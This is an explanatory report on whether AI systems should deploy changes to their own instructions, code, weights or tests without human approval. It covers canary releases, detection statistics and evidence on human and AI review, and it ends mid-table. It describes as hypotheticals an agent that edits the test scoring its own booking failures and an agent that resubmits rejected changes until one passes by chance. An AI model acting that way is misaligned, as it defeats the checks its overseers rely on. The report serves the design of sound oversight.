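# Should AI Systems Ever Ship Changes to Themselves Without Human Sign-Off?

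## What it means for an AI system to change itself

An AI system modifies itself when it changes its own instructions, memory, tools, code, training data or weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), or those of its successor. Products already in use do some of this. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI programs that write software, lists fourteen that keep changes to their own notes, procedures or surrounding code between sessions. The products differ in whether the user must approve changes first. Google's Gemini CLI drafts notes and procedures for itself but applies none until the user approves. Anthropic's Claude Code writes its notes straight to a file, which the user can read and edit later.

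Human sign-off means that a named person must approve a change before it goes live. Gemini CLI requires this approval and Claude Code does not. The difference hardly matters for a note about how someone likes their code formatted, but it matters more when the change reaches thousands of customers or alters the system that will write the next change.

### One change, from proposal to full release

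Suppose an airline's customer-service agent is a language model with access to the booking system. Under one rule in its instructions, it searches for flights as soon as it knows an origin, a destination and a date. A customer asks for a round-trip ticket and gives both dates, but ends up with only the outbound flight. The agent then reviews the conversation and rewrites the rule. For a round trip, it must now select round-trip mode and enter both dates before searching, then check that both flights are included before completing the booking.

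The failure is invented, but *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) lists the new rule among the candidate rules that passed testing on simulated airline-service tasks.

Software companies have a routine for getting a change to users, which they call release engineering. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, sets out its principles. The airline's rule would go through these steps:

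1. Review: someone other than the author reads the proposed change and accepts or rejects it.
2. Automated tests: software runs the changed agent on prepared tasks. Some repeat the original failure. Others are protected cases, tasks the agent already handled well, which can expose a regression (something that worked before the change and works worse after it).
3. Build: software assembles the new rule, the other instructions, the code and the model into one identifiable version, and the same inputs should always produce the same version.
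4. Canary: a small part of the live service gets the new version for a limited time. The rest, called the control, keeps the old one, and an automated comparison shows whether the new version behaves worse.
5. Staged rollout: the new version goes to growing shares of customers, with a pause at each stage. A fixed wait under observation before the next stage is a soak period.
6. Monitoring: measurements of the live service, such as errors and completed bookings, continue after the release.
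7. Rollback: if the measurements turn bad, an operator or a program returns the service to an earlier version.

Any check that a change must pass before it moves to the next stage is a gate.

Much of the software release process already runs without people. Google recommends that computers rather than humans carry out builds, tests and deployments. In its worked example, a bad canary release can trigger an automatic pause and rollback, "perhaps" with a call to a human for help. But the ordinary process still rests on the assumption that a person wrote the change, or at least that a colleague reviewed it.

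The routine still applies to the rule, even though it is a line of text instead of a program. Google says that most of its incidents follow a push of new software or new configuration, and an agent's instructions work much like configuration.

A self-written rule can still skip most of the steps. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a rule after a failure and separate software tests whether the rule may stay. The rule can influence the agent's very next turn, before the test is finished, because a trial can measure a rule's effect only while the rule is in force. The test controls whether the rule persists into later sessions. A canary release also exposes some customers to a change before testing is finished, but it limits how many, whereas a rule in a store that every copy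 of the agent reads has no such limit unless someone builds one.

### Four things the system can change

The agent could have changed something other than its instructions. Zhou and colleagues point out that one failure can become a stored note, a reusable procedure, a change to the agent's workflow or a training example. They leave out another option, which is to change the test itself. Together, these options fall into four kinds.

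| What changes | A possible response to the missing return flight | Can a person read it? | When does it take effect? | Can a person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, memory and settings | Rewrite the booking rule | Yes, in a minute | As early as the next turn of a conversation | Yes, but later notes may have copied it |
| Tools and code of the harness | Make the booking tool refuse a round trip with one flight | Yes, given a programmer | When the service loads the new code | Yes, along with whatever the new code left behind |
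| Training data and weights | Train the model on a corrected conversation | The data, yes; the weights, no | Usually after training and testing, so days or weeks | Only by restoring a whole earlier model |
| Tests and monitors | Change how the test scores a booking with one flight | Usually | At the next test; customers notice nothing at first | Yes, but changes that already passed stay live |

The harness is everything around a model that turns it into an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it to include instructions and memory as well as tools and code. Instructions and memory have their own row because changing them requires no programming and often no release.

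Changes to an agent's written instructions or memory are the easiest to read, but their effects can still be hard to predict. *When Should Agents Remember?* describes a calendar agent whose draft rule covered any request that mentioned the word "reschedule", so it also fired when a user wanted to add a second event, cancel one, or change a reminder. A reviewer could read that rule and miss the problem. These changes also differ in how widely they apply. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a lesson from a failed task is stored in memory and retrieved only when a similar task comes up. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes an agent that didn't look anything up when it already "knew" the answer. This fault appeared across several types of question, so the fix went into the main instructions, where it applied to all of them.

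Deleting a bad instruction usually fixes the problem, except in a system that builds new notes on old ones. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which removing the original harmful procedures recovered only part of the lost performance, because later procedures had inherited their errors.

The size of an edit to harness code is a poor guide to its effect. A misleading note affects the tasks that retrieve it, whereas a changed rule about when to stop or what to check affects every task the harness runs. Code does have the advantage that programmers know how to version, test and restore it. New code also used to arrive slowly, but that advantage is disappearing. DeepSeek Harness, one of the products in the survey, can unload a component and load a revised one while the agent is running.

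Reading is little help in reviewing a change to a model's weights. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at the food-delivery company Keeta that retrains on its own failed conversations. The latest update used 280 corrected decisions, which one person could read in a day or so. But nobody can read what those corrections did to the model's 31 billion parameters, and the corrections themselves are a weak guide to how the model will behave. When the researchers trained on the same corrections with a different standard method, the model began passing customers to a human in the first turn and completed 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with about 94% with the method they adopted.

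Updating a model's weights is usually slower than editing its written instructions, and harder to undo selectively. Keeta's model went through five updates in just under ten weeks, while an edit to the written service policy in the same deployment reaches the model through its input, with no retraining. Weight updates don't have to be slow, since some research systems adjust weights within a single session, a technique called test-time training. Keeta keeps the previous model as a fallback, but restoring it discards the update's good changes along with the bad one.

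Keeta's loop is also an example of recursive self-improvement, in which an improved AI system helps to make the next improvement. Each version's failures are used to train the next version. But the word "self" applies only loosely, because a separate model from an outside company finds the failures, identifies their causes and drafts the corrections, and employees repair faulty tools and policies. The retrained model supplies the experience and acts as its own teacher. "The AI system" has to include the other models in the loop, because hardly anything in use would count as self-modification if the term meant only the model whose weights change.

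Unlike the other kinds of change, changing the tests and monitors need not alter the agent's behaviour. Suppose the airline's agent could edit the test that marked its booking as a failure, so that booking only one of the two flights counts as a success. The records would no longer show the failure, but customers would still have no flight home. Every automated gate in the release sequence depends on these tests and monitors. Chen and colleagues draw their main distinction between systems that improve against a fixed outside standard and systems that also modify the standard. Tayebati and colleagues placed the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases and the promotion records where the agent's tools could not reach them.

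Some research systems change their own evaluators, within limits. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that improve together with the AI reviewers that grade their work. Each reviewer stays frozen for a stretch of the search, and a challenger can replace it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable. This works well in a search, where only scores are at stake, but a company that replaced a faulty test would still have live changes that the old test had let through.

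### Where a person can stand

People use "without sign-off" for at least four arrangements, and they carry different risks.

In the first, the airline's agent rewrites its rule, the tests pass, and the new text goes into use without anyone reading it. Tayebati and colleagues' system can run this way, although it records the case and measured improvement that justified each rule, so someone could check later.

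In the second case, no person approves the release. An employee may well read the new rule, for instance in a daily digest, but the system releases it without waiting for a reply.

Under the third arrangement, a person approves a class of changes in advance. The airline might let its agent reorder the steps of a booking but never change the rules on refunds. A person would then have approved the class that the round-trip rule belongs to but not the rule itself, so the protection depends on how well the class is defined.

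With the fourth, a person can only stop the change after it takes effect. For example, Claude Code's notes take effect first, and the user can delete them later. How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices the problem in time and whether deleting the change also undoes the damage, which it would not do for a passenger already stranded by a bad rule.

One release can fit several of these descriptions. A rule that nobody reads may still belong to an approved class, and an operator may still be able to withdraw it. A person can also approve a change without reading it. At Keeta, an accountable person approves each new model but cannot read what changed, so they rely on test scores and a comparison with the older system. This is human sign-off by the definition above, but it is quite different from reading the airline's two-line rule and agreeing with it.

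When a person reviews a change also matters. In *REPORT-OPS* (2026), a system that writes reports about supercomputer use, a person checks that each proposed instruction change is limited in scope, safe and well formed. The reviewer can accept or reject the change but not rewrite it, and decides before the automated tests, without seeing any results. Criteria set in advance then determine which changes are promoted, and ten of fifteen candidates were. Keeta's approver decides last and has the test results, but the live comparison has already exposed some real customers to the new model.

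Humans can also check a system outside the release process, by reviewing its answers. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a decision agent whose answers human auditors check case by case as part of their normal work. When five or more similar errors accumulate, the system revises one or two rules and replays past cases. The auditors can catch a bad rule from its results without ever looking at the rule. According to the paper, high-confidence cases are expected to bypass the auditors gradually, which would remove this protection from them.

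The usual terms do not separate these arrangements well. In Chen and colleagues' usage, a human in the loop reviews each change, a human on the loop audits outcomes and controls deployment, and a closed loop has no human review. Jiang and colleagues call their system human-on-the-loop, although a person approves every release. Since "on the loop" can therefore describe a system with full sign-off, it is safer to ask what the person sees, at which step, and whether the release waits for their approval.

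### The question, and a weaker relative

The question in this report is when a change that an AI system has made to itself or to its successor may begin to affect real users or real work before a named person has approved that particular change. Approving a class of changes in advance counts as going without sign-off, though it may be a good way of doing so. A change released only to a small test group (a canary release) also counts as affecting real users. A company could reasonably let an unapproved rule reach one customer in a hundred and still require approval before it reaches the rest.

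Ordinary AI-written code raises a weaker version of this problem. If the airline has an AI write a new seat-map page and the page is broken, the mistake doesn't make the AI's later work any worse. But a faulty change to the AI's own instructions carries over into every later task, including writing the next change. The evidence that such a change works is also weaker. Tests can check a page fairly directly, but as Zhou and colleagues argue, a successful patch does not show that the lesson an agent drew from it will help on other tasks.

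At an AI company, an AI system can work on both ordinary software and the code used to build its successor. Zhou and colleagues exclude AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, from their definition of self-evolution because it improves programs and not itself. Chen and colleagues include it among the fragments of a self-improvement loop because some of its discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. The disagreement is about where the code ends up. Chen and colleagues also relay Anthropic's report that, as of May 2026, its model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged. A change to a billing page is ordinary software work, but a change to the program that trains the next Claude modifies the system's successor, even if both look equally routine to a reviewer.

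## How an automated canary test decides

The automated comparison between canary and control can release or withdraw a change with nobody watching. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's internal system, which was then evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Google and Netflix developed Kayenta, an open-source tool, from Netflix's own system. It works inside Spinnaker, which companies use to deploy software.

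### From live traffic to a verdict

Suppose the airline wants to try its agent's new round-trip rule on 5% of customers. A rollout tool, which carries out releases, puts the new version on a small part of the service. It then sends the testing system a list of the canary and control machines and the period to compare. Google keeps releasing and testing separate, so its Canary Analysis Service reads measurements but never changes anything in production.

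Kayenta's developers advise against using the rest of the service as the control. Software that has run for weeks has stored frequently used data where it can reach it quickly. A fresh copy has not, so the new version can look slow only because it has just started. Kaul and Phillips's *Introducing Kayenta* describes the usual remedy, which is to start three fresh copies of each version and compare the two groups. Similarly, if an agent keeps notes, and the old version has a month of notes about customers while the new version has none, the comparison measures the notes as much as the rule.

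Someone also has to choose the metrics. In Google's system, each check uses a statistical function to compare one metric between the canary and the control, and returns a pass or a fail. If a team configures nothing, the system picks standard checks such as the error rate. Google advises ranking metrics by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Error codes and response times work well for an ordinary website, but they would miss the airline's fault, because the booking system correctly processes a request for one flight when the customer wanted two. The airline would need its own metric, such as the share of round-trip requests that end with two flights booked. Where no such count exists, a company can have a second model grade the agent's answers. But Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* points out that a grade is a substitute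 for the outcome the company cares about, and the two can diverge.

In Google's system, one failed check fails the whole release, unless similar past releases usually failed that check too. Kayenta computes a score from 0 to 100 instead. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, it compares two sets of measurements for each metric using a Mann-Whitney U test, which doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. It flags a metric only if it finds a difference at 98% confidence and the difference is large enough to matter. Each group of metrics is scored by the percentage that passed, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores.

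This scoring can let a visible fault through. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests a pass mark of 95 as a starting point. If one of twenty metrics in a single group is bad, the score is 95 and the canary passes. If that metric was the count of missing return flights, the airline releases the fault. An operator can prevent this by marking the metric as critical, so that a serious failure on it sets the whole score to zero. Noise can also hide a fault. In one of Spinnaker's examples, responses take 23% longer and the operator's limit is 20%, but the canary passes because the measurements vary too much to establish a difference.

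Google's system returns PASS, FAIL or, if it can't reach a verdict, NONE. The rollout tool then continues the rollout, rolls it back or alerts a person. In Kayenta, a success promotes the canary, a failure rolls it back, and a score in between can go to a person for approval. That person sees only releases with mixed metrics, so a release with a fault that no metric covers can score as a success and be promoted without their review.

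### Worse than the control, or just as bad

Davidovič and Beyer say their system tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the old version, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. If the old booking rule loses the return flight for one customer in fifty and the new rule does the same, the canary passes. It can also pass if the new rule is only slightly worse, and such small losses can build up over many releases.

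The test compares the canary with a control group because outside events, such as a Monday rush or a failure at a payment company, affect both groups and so cancel out. Google warns against replacing the whole service and comparing measurements from before and after, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in them. But faults can cancel out too. If the canary overloads a database that the control also uses, both slow down and the difference between them disappears. Google therefore recommends also checking absolute targets, such as the share of requests that must succeed.

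The comparison only works if the operator measures the two groups separately. In Google's worked example, a new version fails 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by one percentage point (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). The canary limits the damage, since a full release would have failed a fifth of all requests. But an operator who sees only the total could mistake the one-point rise for ordinary variation, whereas the fault is obvious when errors are split by version.

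Google's system also adjusts what counts as "worse" based on past releases. If a check usually fails when a team releases a certain program, the system starts to ignore that failure. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that by repeatedly retrying a dangerous release, a team can eventually get it accepted as normal. They expected this risk to shrink as engineers investigated failures instead of blindly retrying. An agent that automatically resubmits its rejected changes would bring the risk back. Even if the system never adjusts, retrying makes a bad change more likely to get through. A change with a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

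### How rare a fault can a canary find?

A fault that breaks a fifth of requests shows up almost at once, but rarer faults take more traffic to detect. If the new version fails on a fraction p of requests, and failures are independent, the chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Fault rate | Chance of a failure in 1,000 tasks | In 10,000 tasks | In 100,000 tasks |
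|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An operator usually has the reverse problem. The canary has run without a failure, and the operator wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact method: set (1 − p)^n, the probability of n runs without a failure, equal to 5% and solve for the failure rate p. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies it to AI agents. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage.

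If a canary completes 10,000 tasks with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For a service that handles 50 million tasks a day, that would mean up to about 15,000 failures a day after full release, though the true number may be zero.

A canary on a busier service tests more tasks, but a full release also exposes more tasks to failure, so the canary's limit on daily failures doesn't depend on traffic. If a canary handles a fraction f of steady traffic for t days without a failure, then by the rule of three, up to 3/(f × t) failures a day are still possible after full release. With 5% of traffic for three hours, that is 480 failures a day, whether the service handles 50 million tasks a day or 20,000. This is about one task in 100,000 for the larger service and one in 42 for the smaller.

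Testing on live traffic quickly becomes impractical when even one failure would be serious. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. A small test with no failures provides very little evidence about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test in which 520 prompts produce no harm. Someone who began by giving a 50% chance each to harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 should still give the higher rate a 44% chance after that test.

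Faults that look like existing ones are even harder to detect. Suppose the new rule causes one extra failure in every 1,000 tasks. If that kind of failure never happens otherwise, 3,000 tasks give a 95% chance of seeing it. If 1% of tasks already fail in the same way, the canary test has to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%. A 95% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires more than 100,000 tasks. Metrics that normally stay at zero are therefore valuable for finding rare faults. Google's system handled these metrics worst because it measured only relative changes, and a relative change from zero is undefined. Davidovič and Beyer say this had little practical effect because simple workarounds existed.

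Developers can use a small test of a language model to forecast its worst behavior across many more questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each question produces a bad answer, rather than recording only whether one answer was bad. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of questions, and extrapolate. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This method could help with faults the developer has thought to look for, provided the test questions resemble those in real use, but not with faults nobody has thought of.

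### Checking before the test is over

These calculations assume a fixed number of tasks and one look at the results. A canary operator wants to stop a bad release as soon as possible, which means checking continuously, and an ordinary statistical test does not account for repeated checks. If a test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless change, running it at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first alarm raises that chance to about 19%. With a hundred checks it is about 37%, and with no limit a false alarm is certain eventually. The measured difference between canary and control fluctuates by chance, and each additional check may happen when it is large enough to trigger an alarm.

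False alarms delay good releases and teach people to ignore the test. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which engineers disregarded a canary failure and pushed a broken release, and they attribute many of these problems to mistrust of the automation.

Sequential tests solve the false-alarm problem by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares two main kinds. Spotify uses group sequential tests, which divide the permitted 5% false-alarm rate among the checks and suit data that arrives in batches, for example once a day. Always-valid tests allow a check after every request, and companies including Netflix and Uber have used them.

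Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, developed always-valid tests for counts such as the errors in a canary test; Lindon worked at Netflix. A simplified version shows how such a test works. The canary gets 5% of requests, so if it is no worse than the control, one error in 20 should come from it, at busy and quiet times alike. If it fails twice as often as the control, its share should be two errors in 21. The program keeps a score that starts at 1. After each error, it multiplies the score by how much likelier that error is if the canary is twice as bad than if it is no worse:

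- For an error from the canary, it multiplies by (2/21) ÷ (1/20) = 40/21, or about 1.90.
- For an error from the control, it multiplies by (19/21) ÷ (19/20) = 20/21, or about 0.95.

The program raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Five errors from the canary and four from the control are enough.

If the canary is no worse, the average multiplier is 1/20 × 40/21 + 19/20 × 20/21 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would push its average above 1. This holds for any number of checks, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. Nobody knows in advance that a faulty canary will be exactly twice as bad, so practical versions average over many possible degrees of "worse".

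None of this makes it safe to promote a canary early. A test that stops after ten minutes without a failure has covered only the tasks run in those ten minutes, and the rule of three applies to that number of tasks. Continuous checking also doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed to rule out a rare fault. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* finds that continuous checking widens the margin of error somewhat and leaves the basic relationship between failure rate and sample size unchanged.

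### What a canary needs

The statistics also assume that the canary's tasks are a fair sample of those the change will later handle. Google's guidance is largely about getting such a sample. A canary needs more requests when the requests are more varied. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at night can miss them. The airline would learn little from a quiet Tuesday in February about how well the new rule works for families booking for the summer.

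A canary also has to run long enough for a fault to appear. Google's system needs at least five minutes of data. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per metric for each run, and suggests starting with a three-hour canary made up of three one-hour runs. For services that process long jobs, Google says the canary should last at least as long as one job. By that standard, the airline's canary might have to run for weeks, because some customers will notice a missing return flight only when they try to fly home.

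Each metric should respond to the change and to little else. Google gives the example of a machine that also runs other programs, where total processor use is a poor metric and processor time per request is a better one. The period a metric covers also matters. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the metric counts errors over the past hour, the canary can fail because of errors from before it began.

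The canary and the control should share as few points of failure as possible, though Google accepts that complete separation is rarely practical. Even a customer can connect the two, if the canary's answer to one request changes the customer's next request and that request goes to the control. A shared memory connects agents more directly. If the canary writes a bad note and the control reads it, both behave badly and the test shows no difference.

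Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results and make the state of the service hard to follow. This limits how fast a system can change itself. If each canary takes three hours, a service can run at most eight a day. An agent that proposes fifty changes a day must bundle them, which makes a fault harder to trace, or test each one for less than half an hour.

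### How many failures canaries prevent

The best-known estimate comes from Waze, Google's navigation app, which found that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019), which reports the estimate, doesn't explain how Waze reached it and promotes a tool that Google helped to build, so the figure is best treated as rough.

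Google had trouble measuring the benefit of its system. Davidovič and Beyer's team considered ignoring some failed verdicts to see what happened, but decided that the severity of an outage depends on too many other things for this to give a clear answer. Instead, they read postmortems of large outages to find ones the system could have stopped. They conclude that the system has likely prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a postmortem, and that groups without it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may also differ in other ways.

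Davidovich and Chamley describe a release process that Waze was still trying out, which paused after the canary for an operator to confirm the result. They recommend either a pause like this or a trial period in which the result doesn't affect the release, until the team has seen enough correct results to trust the test. They also suggest checking that the test fails a version with a deliberate fault and passes when the canary and the control run identical software. Once the team trusts the test, it can stop requiring an operator's confirmation. Waze had a practical reason to want this: one of its engineers told Kaul and Phillips that with more than 1,000 release pipelines, any human step in the canary analysis could be "a huge blocker".

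## What human approval catches, and what happens when it is removed

A required approval delays every release, so it has to stop enough bad ones to justify the wait. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary software, where people wrote the changes and other people approved them.

### Approval from outside the team

Many companies send changes for approval to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, a research programme run by Google, surveys software professionals about how their teams release changes and how often those changes fail. Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed its data from 2014 to 2017 for *Accelerate* (2018). Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* recounts their finding that teams that needed outside approval released less often, took longer to get a change out and recovered more slowly from failures. Outside approval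 had no correlation with how often changes failed. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that its 2019 research also found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures.

These are only correlations between survey answers. A company whose systems break easily may set up a board for that reason, and a board that prevented some failures could then appear to make no difference. DORA also proposes that slow approval causes harm by making teams save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Its data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

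Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports separate research in which sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with availability or failure rates. Effective change management in general did correlate strongly with availability. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that Britain's financial regulator found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some firms' boards rejected no changes in 2019. These approval rates suggest that the boards catch little, though teams may prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will examine it.

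None of this is evidence against human sign-off in general. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, alongside automated tests. It objects to approvers who are too far from the change to understand it.

### What reviewers find in code

Colleagues who read the code seem to help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which greater participation in review was associated with fewer defects after release, though this too is a correlation. Most issues reviewers raise are about how easy the code will be to maintain, not whether it works. When changes are larger, a smaller share of comments are useful, and reviewers have particular trouble with faults that depend on code outside the part they are reading. The calendar agent's "reschedule" rule was hard to review for a similar reason.

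About 1% of code review comments concern security, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), although most changes probably contain no security fault. Many approvals also leave no sign of scrutiny. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies finding that 64.7% of pull requests (proposed code changes) had no comments and 18% had an approval of the "looks good to me" kind. A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, so these figures don't show how many people approved without reading. Even a careful reviewer who objects can be overruled, as some of OpenAI's testers were before a model update in 2025.

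### Vercel stops requiring review for low-risk changes

Vercel, a web hosting company, saw the same pattern in a large repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and every one used to need a person's approval. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that more than half of the approvals came without a comment and 18% came in under five minutes. The average change waited 29 hours to be merged into the shared code. An AI agent now merges 58% of changes without a human reviewer, and the average wait has fallen to 10.9 hours.

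A language model sorts the changes by risk. It reads the title, the description and the altered lines, quotes the lines that bear on risk, explains its reasoning and only then picks a label:

- High risk covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. A person must approve these changes.
- Low risk covers visual design, tests, documentation, code reorganisation and features that are still switched off. The agent approves these, though the author can still ask for a reviewer.

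Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and changes to some protected parts of the code always go to a person. A change also goes to a person if the model fails or returns an invalid answer.

The risk label describes how much damage a type of change could do, not whether a particular change works, so any bug has to show up in tests or after release. The model also marks only 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in twelve could skip review unless a fixed rule caught it.

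Vercel introduced the system in stages. At first, the model labelled changes without affecting their approval, while engineers spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. Its labels then appeared on every pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes. Low-risk changes started to skip review only after that. Vercel had decided in advance to stop if reverts (undoing changes) or rollbacks rose above three times their usual rate, or if the engineers turned against the system.

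During the trial, Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that a person reviewed. Only one rollback involved an incident. It followed a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of reviews raising a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of that rise may be because reviewers saw labels marking the changes as risky. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with little scrutiny fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

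The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed changes is weaker than it looks. Authors chose whether to ask for a reviewer and were probably more likely to ask for one when they had doubts, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier from the start. The sample of unreviewed changes is also small. By the rule of three, no reverts in 671 changes is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.45%, slightly above the 0.39% for reviewed changes. Revert counts also exclude faults that no one noticed and faults that an engineer fixed with a further change.

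Vercel also sells AI tools and chose which figures to publish. Phamous and colleagues say a successful attack on the model could, at worst, get one low-risk change approved. But an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low risk, and the fixed rules would stop that only in the protected code.

The categories would need adjusting for self-modification. A rewritten booking rule is a few lines of text, so a sorter could mistake it for documentation, even though it changes what the agent does for every customer.

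### StrongDM ships code that nobody reads

StrongDM, which makes software for managing who can access company systems, went much further than Vercel, which kept human review for security changes. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a three-person team working on a security product under rules that forbid people to write or review the code.

Instead of review, the team tests what the software does. It writes scenarios that each describe something a user wants to do, and often stores them where the coding agents can't see them, so the agents can't write code just to pass. A language model then judges what share of the runs would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services that its product connects to.

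Hidden scenarios are a good defence against an agent that games its own tests, but they cover only the situations someone thought of. Agents also built both the product and the imitation services, so if an agent misunderstands how Slack handles a permission, the same mistake could appear in both and the test would pass. The team reduces this risk by checking that widely used software written for the real services also works with the imitations. Willison visited the team and was impressed, but he gives no defect or outage rates, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how often the resulting software fails.

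### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Replacing a human reviewer with an AI is a less drastic change. Yang and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the rest came to light afterwards. The models weren't told there was a bug to find.

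The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from a best score of 47.7% five months earlier. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but it missed a fifth of those they had caught. Together, people and the model would have caught 82.1% (the half that people caught, plus 64.2% of the other half). The researchers chose the even split between caught and missed bugs, so it doesn't show that human reviewers catch half of all bugs. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

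The combined figure may be optimistic for another reason. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time.

The models' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs in these changes were visible from the changed lines alone, but this explained only about a fifth of the drop. Across the leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file with the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. An agent that modifies itself would often write the description of its own change.

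*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates, with older models and simpler set-ups. The best systems in the study found about a third of the known defects in 174 changes. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A company that judged the product by how useful its comments were could easily overestimate how many bugs it stops.

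Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide what gets merged. Yang and colleagues would allow merging without human supervision only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

### When the reviewer and the author are the same model

An AI reviewer adds less if it misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the change. Suppose the first AI's check of its own work and the reviewer's check each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 9% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 30% do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family miss nearly the same faults because they share training data and methods. Without a separate specification, the reviewer also has only the code itself to check against.

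Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the overlap is greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested 48 AI-written versions of one missile-defence program on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a different model would have to interpret too. Taking the majority answer from three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

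*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in documents and code that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and Song didn't manually check the program that matched reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

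The reviewer's ability matters. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each model review both models' solutions without running them. The reviewer could accept a solution or rewrite it.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
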